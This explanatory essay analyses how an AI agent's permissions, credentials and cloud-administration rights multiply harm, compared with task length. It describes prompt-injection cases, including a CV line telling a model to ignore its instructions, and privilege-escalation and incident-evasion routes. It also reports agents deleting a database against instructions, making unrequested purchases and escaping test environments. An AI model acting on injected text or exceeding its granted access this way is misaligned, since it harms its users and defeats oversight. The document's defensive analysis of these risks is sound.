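# Standing permissions, credentials and financial authority as multipliers of harm from AI agents

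## What it means to give an AI agent access

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act. A chatbot without tools only produces text, which has no further effect until a person does something with it. An agent also produces text, but the software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as running code, calling a service, changing a file, sending a message or making a payment. The possible actions depend on the agent's access, which is everything it can reach and change with its combined tools, credentials, permissions and budgets.

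*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says that research on how people might lose control of AI systems has concentrated on what the systems can do and are inclined to do, and proposes looking at access as well. One measure of ability that gets particular attention is the length of the tasks an agent can complete. A rival claim is that the breadth of an agent's access can matter more for catastrophic harm. On this view, an agent that makes one mistake with an administrator's password may do more damage than one that works coherently for days on an isolated test machine. Judging this claim requires some terms, most of them from computer security and some of them fifty years old.

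### From an instruction to an action

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces a user's small request through an agent: to document next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The paper covers OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and the many agents similar to it.

The message arrives at a gateway, which checks whether the sender is allowed to talk to the agent. The runtime, an ordinary program that surrounds the language model, then builds a prompt from the request, the earlier conversation, stored notes such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns structured text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case the weather service, the place and the dates. The runtime parses that text, makes the call, adds the result to the list of messages and runs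 the model again. This time the model outputs a request to write to the spreadsheet. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit.

The runtime edits the spreadsheet, and the model never touches it. If the file is stored with an online office service, the runtime has to pass that service's checks using a credential, which is a secret or token (a password, an API key, a wallet key) that a system accepts as proof of authority. The runtime sends the credential with its request. The service looks up whose authority the credential represents, checks whether that authority includes permission to write to this file, and either writes the rows or returns an error. A permission is an authorisation to perform a given kind of action on a given resource.

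*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that security engineers still cite, describes this arrangement as a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard. The guard checks only that something he knows matches something the visitor has. He does not check whether the rows are correct or whether the user wanted that particular file overwritten.

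### The forms a grant takes

The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's own login. The agent works in the person's browser session or signs in with the saved password, and the service usually can't distinguish it from the person. The agent can therefore do anything the person is allowed to do, including change the account's settings.

A service account is an identity that an administrator creates for a program. It can give much less access than a human login, since the administrator chooses its permissions one by one. But several programs may share one account, and nobody may remember why it has each of its permissions. An API key is a long string that a program sends with each request to a service. Anyone who has the string can use it, often until someone revokes it, and on some services one key gives access to the whole account.

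OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorise one application to act at another service without sharing a password. The application receives a token that lists its permissions, called scopes, such as reading a calendar. The token usually expires, but a companion token can often renew it. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to tools. As of June 2025, its authorisation rules called for tokens that have limited scopes and work at only one service, according to the company TinyFish.

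An AI agent often inherits the access of the application it runs in, without anyone granting it permissions of its own. Suppose a company adds an assistant to its customer-support application. The application reaches the customer database through a single account, which can read and edit every record because the application has to serve every customer. The application's code limits what each employee can do by offering only certain screens and buttons. The assistant's tools use the same account, so if the assistant can write its own database queries, it can bypass those limits and edit any record, even though no one has changed any permissions.

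Pirch and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents that people install at home. These agents need keys for the language model, logins for the user's services, and access to local files. In many of them, the model, tools, memory and file access share one trust domain, with no security barriers between them. In all four agents they tested, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. Some of the security rules were written as instructions to the model in a configuration file. Such instructions influence the model's output, but later text can override them.

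### Affordances and permissions

Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* defines affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to an AI system, such as an internet connection. *The Loss of Control Playbook* adopts this definition and uses the example of a social media site to distinguish affordances from permissions. An agent may be able to reach the site and read posts but lack permission to publish. It may also have permission to publish but no way to reach the site, in which case the permission has no effect until someone connects the agent.

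Distinguishing the affordance from the permission is useful because different people control them. The operator of the agent's machine can remove the affordance by cutting the connection, while the permission to post is a setting on the account. The distinction also explains why a list of an agent's tools is a poor guide to its access. Two agents with the same email tool have very different access if one may only save drafts and the other can send messages.

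Some kinds of access let an agent gain more. The *Playbook* gives the example of an AI system with access to cloud account creation and credential management, which it could use to allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Saltzer and Schroeder described the general problem earlier. To find out whether O'Hara could ever read file X, they wrote, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara may change who has access, whether O'Hara may change who may make that change, and so on. An accurate inventory of an agent's access must likewise cover the permissions it could change, at every level, as well as those it already has.

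### Standing permissions and least privilege

A standing permission stays in force whether or not a current task needs it. The alternative is just-in-time access, in which a person or system grants the permission when a task needs it and withdraws it when the task ends. The Unix `sudo` command has long offered a modest version of this by giving an ordinary user administrator's rights for one job only.

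A standing permission differs from a temporary one mainly in how long it is exposed to misuse. An agent that updates a company's website once a week may need to write to the site for only ten minutes. A standing permission covers all 10,080 minutes of the week, and a bug, a hostile message or a stolen copy of the key can lead to misuse at any time. Withdrawing a permission can also be difficult. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that cutting off a user halfway through a job may badly disrupt the work, but letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file turns out to be sensitive.

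Their paper also contains the classic statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their first reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even when there is no attacker. It also reduces unintended interactions between privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They offered it, along with seven other design principles, as a warning sign for designers and said explicitly that it was not an absolute rule.

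"The job" is hard to define in advance for an agent. A payroll program's job is known when a company installs it, but a general-purpose agent gets its job from the next message, which may be about the weather or the company's bank account. An agent with enough access for any request the user might plausibly make is therefore over-privileged, meaning it has more access than the task requires, for nearly every request the user does make. Access can be narrowed for each task, but this takes engineering work and makes the agent less convenient to use.

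Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that could be harmed if a person or program misused one identity or credential. The blast radius of a token that opens one spreadsheet is just that spreadsheet. A key to a cloud provider's control plane, the administrative interface customers use to create, change and delete their cloud resources, may put every server a company rents at risk. Misuse here includes honest error, because a credential allows the same damage whether the agent holding it follows a criminal's instructions or misreads its owner's.

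### The confused deputy

Operating systems mostly use ambient authority. A program only has to name an object and an operation, and the action succeeds if the program's identity has the right permission. The program does not present separate authority for each request. Programs on Windows and Unix ordinarily run this way, with all the rights of whoever started them.

The standard example of what can go wrong comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler collected statistics about its own use in a file in that directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let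 each user name a file to receive debugging output, and one day a user typed the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The faulty line of code is surprisingly hard to find. The compiler could not reject file names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. Checking for the name of the billing file would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. Hardy says the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the staff later granted the compiler the licence.

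The compiler, in Hardy's words, "serves two masters". It held authority from the user who ran it and from its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for each file. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Tymshare first added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred a capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, but cannot make it write to the billing file because he has no ticket for that file.

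### Prompt injection

An AI agent can be in the same position as the compiler. For example, an agent might hold a token for its user's mailbox so that it can sort the mail every morning. A stranger sends an email asking the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction, it produces an ordinary tool call, and the runtime attaches the token. The mail service then receives a valid request from the user's account, with no record that the stranger's email prompted it. The stranger was allowed to send mail to this mailbox but not to read it.

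In a prompt injection attack, an agent reads text in an email, web page or file and wrongly follows it as an instruction. Simpler applications are vulnerable too. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote it mainly to discourage comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next token in a sequence. Developers can mark untrusted passages or train the model to give them less weight,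 but these measures only make an attack less likely to work.

He therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". His rule for estimating the harm is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker could use the agent's tools directly. This seems the right way to work out a blast radius, although it is too pessimistic as a forecast because many attempts fail. It implies that an agent that reads mail from strangers should have only the tools its owner would let strangers use.

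Hardy's remedy only partly works for AI agents. An agent with a ticket for a single file cannot overwrite any other, even if a hostile web page misleads it. But an agent that sorts mail needs access to the mailbox, which is where the hostile text arrives. Agents also have a harder time telling their two masters apart. The compiler received its instructions and its file names through separate channels, whereas all four agents in the study by Pirch and colleagues put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, where the output of one tool could influence the next call.

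### Task length, running time and number of actions

The other side of the comparison, how long an agent works coherently, needs equal care. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the unit is human time. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time t:

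P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

METR estimates a and b for each agent. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses one half, which is e^(a/b). Task length here measures difficulty, as the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR says plainly that it is not the time an agent can act on its own. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review as saying that readers often misinterpret the chart.

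The time-horizon scale is uneven even as a measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

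The tasks that AI agents can complete have quickly grown longer. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a set of tasks that includes far longer ones. The best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information.

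How long an agent runs by the clock is a separate matter. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and look fewer things up. Clock time can also change for the same tasks. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra, with new software around it, completes the tasks in Mind2Web, a test of computer use, 1.9 times faster than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol set-up.

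The number of actions an agent takes is also different from the length of its tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. An agent that answers customers' emails day and night for a month might run for 700 hours and send 50,000 messages without doing anything that takes a person more than five minutes. Deleting a company's database can take a single command. An agent or a person with the right credential can do it in a few seconds, which puts it among the shortest tasks on METR's scale.

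## Why access can matter more than how long an agent works

The main argument for focusing on access is that if a single command can delete a company's database, the length of the tasks an agent can finish is a poor guide to the damage it could do. A simple model, which is only an illustration and does not come from the literature, helps show how far this argument applies.

### The greatest loss within reach

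Let A be the permissions an agent holds and k the largest number of actions it may take, where an action is one call that the runtime makes for it. Then W(A, k) is the greatest loss that any sequence of at most k actions could cause, starting from A. This worst case covers every sequence the permissions allow, including many that the agent would almost never produce. Raising k or adding a permission cannot lower W, because the agent could stop early or leave the permission unused. How steeply W rises with k depends on which permissions A contains.

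Suppose A includes the right to delete the customer database and its backups. A single call can then cause most of the loss this agent could ever cause the company, so W is high at k = 1 and hardly rises as k increases. An agent that can stay on task for only five minutes can cause that loss, and one that can work for a week can add little to it. The more capable agent may be safer if it makes fewer mistakes.

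At the other extreme, A may be narrow and closed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs continuously and unsupervised in the background of an application. It could make a million calls and produce nothing worse than a million wrong sums. "Closed" means that no permitted action adds a permission and that no person or program with wider access acts on the results unchecked. The second condition matters because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out, even a system that only produces text has indirect influence when people rely on its recommendations. If a payroll program used the agent's sums unchecked, errors could affect the whole payroll. Where both conditions hold, W stays under a fixed ceiling however large k becomes. Some coding agents depend on a ceiling that is only as reliable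 as their sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage they can do. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), the agent Codex CLI can offer a "full-auto" mode because it runs in a sandbox.

A small permission keeps W low only if someone also caps the total. An agent that may refund customers up to $50 at a time can do little harm with one refund, but 50,000 refunds of $50 cost $2.5 million. Each refund can add up to $50 to W until the money runs out, so the number of refunds matters as much as their size. A limit on total refunds would restore the ceiling on W.

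The argument for access is weakest where A contains a route to more permissions. An agent that can manage cloud credentials might create a new identity, give it administrator's rights and then use those rights to delete every server. W is low at one or two actions and jumps at three. Real routes can be much longer, and the agent has to find them, so much of the danger depends on its ability to carry out many steps correctly. If a route takes 20 steps and each succeeds independently 90% of the time, the agent completes it in about 12% of attempts, compared with about 82% if each step succeeds 99% of the time. An administrator can still close the route by revoking the permission its first step needs, unless the agent finds access that nobody granted.

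### Expected loss

W leaves out how likely the loss is. A rough yearly figure comes from multiplying three numbers:

expected loss = actions per year × chance that an action is harmful × average loss per harmful action

If an agent performs 100,000 actions a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, it will take one harmful action a year on average. In this example, that action costs $10,000 under a narrow grant of access and $50 million under a broad one.

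| | 100,000 actions a year | 200,000 actions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow grant | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Broad grant | $50 million | $100 million |

Doubling the number of actions doubles the expected loss, but replacing the narrow grant with the broad one multiplies it by 5,000. For the expected loss to reach $50 million under the narrow grant, the agent would have to take 500 million actions a year, about 16 every second, or its error rate would have to rise to one action in 20.

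Doubling any of the three factors in the formula doubles the result. Access matters more in the example because the loss per action varies 5,000-fold and the number of actions only twofold. With other ranges, the number of actions can matter more. If one firm's agent takes a thousand actions a year and another firm's fleet takes a hundred million, that 100,000-fold difference outweighs the difference between the two grants. Which factor matters more therefore depends on how much each one varies among the choices people actually face.

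On that point, the case for access is fairly good, because an administrator can change the possible loss by a factor of thousands in an afternoon by assigning one role instead of another. If task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the pace Faisal reported, it will grow about tenfold in a year and take nearly four years to grow 5,000-fold. Losses may not rise in proportion to task length.

The $50 million figure deserves more suspicion because it assumes that every harmful action under the broad grant is a disaster, whereas most errors by an agent with administrator's rights may be minor. Suppose that only one harmful action in a thousand costs $50 million and the others cost $10,000. The average is then about $60,000, which makes the broad grant six times as costly as the narrow one. But each such agent still has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50 million loss in a given year,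 so a thousand companies with one such agent each should expect about one such loss a year among them. The average is useful for setting a budget, but someone worried about catastrophe has more reason to look at W.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) build a more detailed version from the formula banks use for loans. Both are economists in the US Federal Reserve system, writing in a personal capacity. A bank multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan it would then lose and by the amount lent. Nagaraj and Lee replace these with the probability of a harmful action, its severity and the agent's blast radius. Severity is lower when the harm is more likely to be caught in time and repaired, so a deletion that a backup always reverses counts for little.

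In their version the number of actions enters through the first factor. If each step has a chance h of being harmful and T steps pass before anyone reviews the work, the probability of at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − h)^T

Under the formula, doubling T multiplies this probability by 1 + (1 − h)^T, which is never more than two. That is a milder increase than they describe when they write that the probability rises "super-linearly" for small h. For the agent with 100,000 actions and a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm per action, doubling T raises the probability from 63% to 86%.

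Nagaraj and Lee's more important point is that the factors rise together. A single attack can induce harmful actions, suppress the alarms that would have caught them and exploit previously unused permissions. Banks face a similar problem with unused credit lines, which borrowers tend to draw on when they are in trouble. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the factors' separate averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of the simulated episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. A standing permission that no task uses can therefore look harmless in ordinary records but still add fully to the harm during an attack.

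### Mistakes, injected instructions, stolen keys and misaligned goals

Access enlarges the harm from at least four different triggers, and they differ in how much skill they require of the agent.

An agent doesn't need to work for long to make a harmful mistake. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites an AI system that deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. It also cites OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, which bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The paper classifies both as deviations, too limited and too easily contained to count as loss of control. These errors caused losses because of the access the agents had. With a read-only copy of the data, the first agent would have received an error message, and without a means of payment, Operator would have had to ask its user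 for a card.

An agent's mistakes happen more or less wherever it is working, so the average loss describes them reasonably well. With prompt injection, an attacker who controls the agent's next call can target the most valuable thing within reach, which brings the likely loss closer to W. This is why David C's rule is to assume that the attacker could use the agent's tools directly. The agent needs only enough competence to carry out the instruction, which is very little when the action takes a single call.

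Someone who steals an agent's credential can send requests from other software, at any speed, and the agent's step limit, its instructions and any approval screen in its runtime no longer apply. The loss then depends on what the credential opens and how soon someone revokes it, not on how long the agent could have worked coherently. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that company agents usually run with the access of the employee who created them, so an intruder who compromises such an agent gains all of its creator's access. This inherited access can also leak data without an intruder. A healthcare governance professional quoted in the paper described how an employee cleared to see patient information could build an agent and share it with a colleague who had no clearance, and the colleague could then get the information from the agent.

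An agent's ability matters most when it has a misaligned goal, meaning a goal that differs from what its developers or operators intended. Such an agent might plan a long series of actions, hide some of them or look for ways to extend its access. Broad access makes much of that work unnecessary. An agent that already has permission to make a single destructive call can do serious damage without a plan. If its permissions are narrow and closed, it has to break out of them first.

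Some security writers go further and treat access as the main issue. *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, concludes that authority has replaced intelligence as "the primary security question". It discusses incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments while pursuing their assigned tasks. These incidents only partly support the conclusion. Anthropic's models got out through a configuration error, but OpenAI's reportedly gained access through their own ability, by finding and exploiting an unknown vulnerability.

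### Apollo Research's framework

Stix and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, give a more careful argument for starting with access. Their framework consists of deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context means what an AI system is for and where it operates. A system that transcribes archive documents for an army operates in the same environment as one that helps select targets, but only the second is in what they call a high-stakes context. In such a context, a malfunction would probably have severe effects, and complexity and time pressure make it likely to spread before anyone can stop it. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. They would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

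For deployments that go ahead, they recommend asking whether the task needs each affordance, what actions each one would make possible and which of those actions permissions could block. They also want operators to consider whether a future AI system could persuade a poorly informed user to grant it more affordances.

AI companies have often based their safety policies on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stricter precautions. Stix and colleagues doubt that policymakers can yet use such thresholds against loss of control. Researchers disagree about which capabilities an AI system would need to cause loss of control. Even when they agree on one, such as the ability to survive and spread without human help, they disagree about its components, including whether the system must be able to copy itself. They also cannot say what level of any capability is dangerous. In 2025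 Anthropic defined one of its thresholds as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind defined a comparable one by how much an AI system had already accelerated AI progress. Several moderate abilities might also be dangerous together, which separate thresholds would miss.

An operator can list and remove permissions without settling any of these disputes. That is a strong practical argument about what people can act on now, but it does not establish that access contributes more to catastrophic harm than capability does. Stix and colleagues say that a framework based on capabilities and inclinations would be "intuitive and ideal" if it were workable. Access also has a threshold problem, since nobody has shown how much is too much.

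Stix and colleagues do not expect restrictions on access to hold forever, because as AI systems improve, companies and governments will gain more by giving them wider permissions in more sensitive places. They predict that society will eventually enter a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough capability, resources, affordances and permissions to cause loss of control, or could acquire what it lacks, and only a catalyst is missing. People may create this state by granting the access, or an AI system may create it by getting around its limits. The catalyst may be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, a failure unrelated to the system's goals. The definition includes both access and capability and does not rank one above the other.

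From there they argue that loss of control would probably follow eventually, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction while in service. That conclusion requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. A constant 1% chance each year adds up to about 63% over a century, but a chance that starts at 1% and halves every year adds up to only about 2%, however long the state lasts. The argument therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than new dangers appear. One reason for pessimism, from Stix and colleagues, is that every change in a system's abilities or access creates a new risk profile.

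### Autonomy as the multiplier

A rival view emphasises how independently an agent acts. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal for deciding who should have access to which AI systems, that "autonomy multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction". They therefore push highly autonomous systems towards the most restricted tier, even if their capabilities alone would put them lower. Without a person checking its work and stopping a bad plan early, an agent may build a hundred further actions on its first error. In Nagaraj and Lee's terms, autonomy raises the number of steps before review and lowers the chance of catching harm in time.

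But Toh and Jain's autonomy scale includes a good deal of access. It runs from 0, for a system that only responds to prompts, to 4. At level 3 the agent has "delegated authority over external actions", and at level 4 it can acquire resources or modify its own deployment. Because these are permissions, part of the apparent effect of autonomy is an effect of access.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and treats this as a choice separate from the agent's capability and environment. An agent can therefore have a great deal of autonomy but almost no access, like the unsupervised calculator agent, or extensive access but little autonomy, like an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback.

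The value of supervision depends on the kind of permission. A weekly review of refunds limits the loss to about a week's worth, but a weekly review of database deletions comes too late if nobody can restore the data. Nagaraj and Lee prove a formal version of this: for irreversible harm, only prevention can satisfy a strict safety limit, however much is spent on detection or repair. Their proof assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action, but a person who must approve a deletion beforehand might well stop it. An agent's autonomy therefore still matters when a single call can cause a disaster, provided the approver actually examines the request.

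Sienicki and Sienicki object to looking for a single multiplier. They describe five dimensions of an AI system: capability, autonomy, external access, persistence (how long and how continuously it operates) and strategic competence (the ability to anticipate and adapt to opposition). Multiplying all five would give a total risk of zero whenever one of them was zero, even though a system with no autonomy can help a malicious user and a single action can do lasting damage without any persistence. They also write that "duration is not a measure of danger by itself", since a process may run for a long time under tight constraints.

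Sienicki and Sienicki propose a separate function for each of four ways harm could arise: misaligned AI, human misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure. Capability, access and weak safeguards appear in all four functions, while autonomy, persistence and strategic competence appear only in the one for misaligned AI. This fits the idea that access matters more widely than duration, but they warn that a factor missing from a function may still be relevant, and they have not fitted the functions to any data.

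A scoring method for banks illustrates the danger they have in mind. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, rate an agent's potential impact I from 1 to 10, its autonomy D from 1 to 5 and its tools T from 0 to 20. The risk score is

R = 0.6 × (I × D) + 0.4 × T

A score below 15.2 puts an agent in the lowest of three tiers. An agent with an impact of 9 and the maximum score for tools falls in that tier if a person must approve its every action, because it scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 20 = 13.4. But the impact is still 9 if the reviewer approves a bad request without reading it, or if a thief steals the credential and bypasses the reviewer, so the multiplication wrongly counts human approval as a reduction in the damage itself.

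The objection about zeros doesn't apply to the expected-loss formula, because an agent that takes no actions causes no loss through its actions. The objection about independence still applies, because the three numbers must describe the same agent under the same conditions. For example, a chance of harm measured during normal operation can't be used to estimate losses during an attack.

### Risk and autonomy in actual use

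Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the best public data on how risk and autonomy combine in real use. The company sampled 998,481 individual tool calls from its public API, which other firms use to build agents on its Claude models. It also examined customers' sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, where it could follow a piece of work from start to finish.

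For the API sample, Claude itself scored each call for risk and for autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. A risk of 1 meant that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and a 10 meant possible substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. These are some of the groups they picked out as high in risk or in autonomy:

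| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building disguised back doors that steal API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that systems are running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |

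The agents that checked systems worked very independently on tasks where failure hardly mattered. The agents that moved chemicals followed human instructions closely and could have done more harm. Few groups scored high on both autonomy and risk, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest were security tests. These extreme examples show that high autonomy and high risk can each occur without the other, but they don't show how strongly the two are related overall.

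Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible; Anthropic gives the example of emailing a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. Human involvement appeared less common on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%), which is a reason not to treat autonomy and task difficulty as independent.

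In the Claude Code data, a turn is the time an agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious projects explain part of it.

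People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They appear to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That works well for code that a programmer can test and undo, but it gives much less protection when a permission lets the agent do damage in one call.

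The figures date from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have since become more widely used. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

Claude labeled the actions and scored their risk without fixed criteria for each score, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging how dangerous any one of them is. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data to check the labels. Where they could check, Claude sometimes found human involvement that was not there, so the true level of supervision is probably lower than the reported figures. Claude also could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test, and Anthropic does not know whether the cryptocurrency trades took place.

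The study has two more basic gaps on the question of access. Anthropic could not link API calls into sessions, so a series of harmless-looking steps towards wider permissions would appear as separate low-risk calls. The scores also describe the actions agents took, not the access they held. An agent that used an administrator's key to read a log file would get a low risk score for that call, even if the same key could delete the server.

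## Production systems and cloud administration

A production system is the one a company's customers use. Engineers usually keep a second copy, called staging, where they try changes first. Companies commonly rent the machines, disks and networks for both from a cloud provider and manage them through its control plane, so an agent with the right credential can manage them too.

### How a control plane works

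An application connects directly to its database to read and write rows. Creating the database, enlarging it, opening it to the internet or deleting it requires a request to the control plane, a separate program that the provider runs. If the request passes the usual credential check, the provider's automation carries it out on as many machines as needed. Buttons on the provider's web page usually send the same requests. For example, the hosting company Railway uses one interface for both the customer's dashboard and the customer's scripts, according to its *Public API*.

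The size of a request's effect does not depend on the request's length. A company may take years to fill a database, but the request to delete it contains little more than the name of the operation and an identifier. One request can also make a private storage area public, or give a stranger's account an administrator's role, which leaves the files intact but changes who controls them.

Rate limits don't help much, because a single request may be enough to cause serious harm, and Railway allows customers on its Pro plan 50 a second. Spare copies of a system often fail together because they belong to the same account. In May 2026 Google suspended several cloud accounts, including Railway's. The suspension took Railway's network control plane offline even though Railway had spread it across several data-centre zones, according to a post by Railway's chief executive in Backlist's *Railway outage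 postmortem* (2026).

### The worst single action

Four common kinds of access can be compared by the most harmful call each one allows:

| Access | Worst single action | What bounds the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading customer data | Retrieving every record, which may then leak | How much the credential can read |
| Writing to one database | Deleting or falsifying all of its contents | The harm starts in one database, and a backup may reverse it |
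| Deploying software | Putting a harmful program into service | Whatever the application itself can reach |
| Administering identities | Making an outsider an administrator | Only a limit that the agent cannot change |

Read access to one system may give an agent access to others. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) found exposed secrets, such as passwords and API keys, in 23% of the code repositories it analysed. An agent that can read such a repository has, in effect, whatever access those secrets give.

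An agent with write access to a database can do more harm by quietly falsifying records than by deleting them, because people notice deletion quickly. Railway offers a service that can restore a database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks. If an agent corrupts prices in January and nobody notices until March, every version the service can restore contains the wrong prices.

An agent with deployment rights can indirectly use an application's permissions, because the code it deploys runs with them. An agent that cannot open the customer database may still be able to deploy a program that can. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, demonstrated a related problem on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. A GitHub workflow is a file of automated steps that test or release software after an event such as a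 code change. When a workflow ran a plug-in the researchers had written, the plug-in used the workflow's write access to add another workflow to the project. They called this a classic confused deputy, the term for a program tricked into misusing its authority. They also found that every step in a workflow could read the secrets meant for any other step.

The right to administer identities is the broadest of the four because its holder can create the other three. Let G be all the permissions an agent can grant, to itself or to an identity it controls, and suppose that one call grants them. In the notation used earlier for the greatest loss within reach,

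W(A, k + 1) ≥ W(G, k)

for every k. Whatever someone holding G could do in k calls, the agent can do in one more. If G covers the whole account, no other permission in the account offers more than a head start of one call. The owner can shrink G with a permission boundary, a ceiling on what an identity may hold whatever anyone grants it, provided the agent cannot edit the boundary.

An agent that can manage identities can also interfere with the response to an incident. It can create a second identity that keeps working after someone revokes the first, remove the owners' access, or give itself permission to delete the backups. Some of this can also happen by mistake. For example, an agent tidying up old accounts could lock out the only person who knows how to restore the data.

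Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which includes changing who may do what. The weights determine how much of its budget an agent uses when it asks for more access, and the paper states that they are not estimates of loss. As estimates, they would greatly understate how much more harm administering can do than writing. They would also rank reading too low for a hospital, where disclosure may be the worst outcome, and Parkinson and colleagues handle confidentiality separately for that reason.

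### What makes damage recoverable

Backups can restore deleted data, but they cannot undo a leak of private records. Whether they help after a deletion depends first on whether the credential that deleted the original could also delete the copies. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for customers who use the Postgres database, warns that wiping a volume (a virtual disc) deletes all of that volume's backups, so they can help after a bad software update but not after the volume is lost. Google Cloud's *About backups* says that Google keeps volume backups in separate vaults, so a customer who loses a volume can restore them to a new one.

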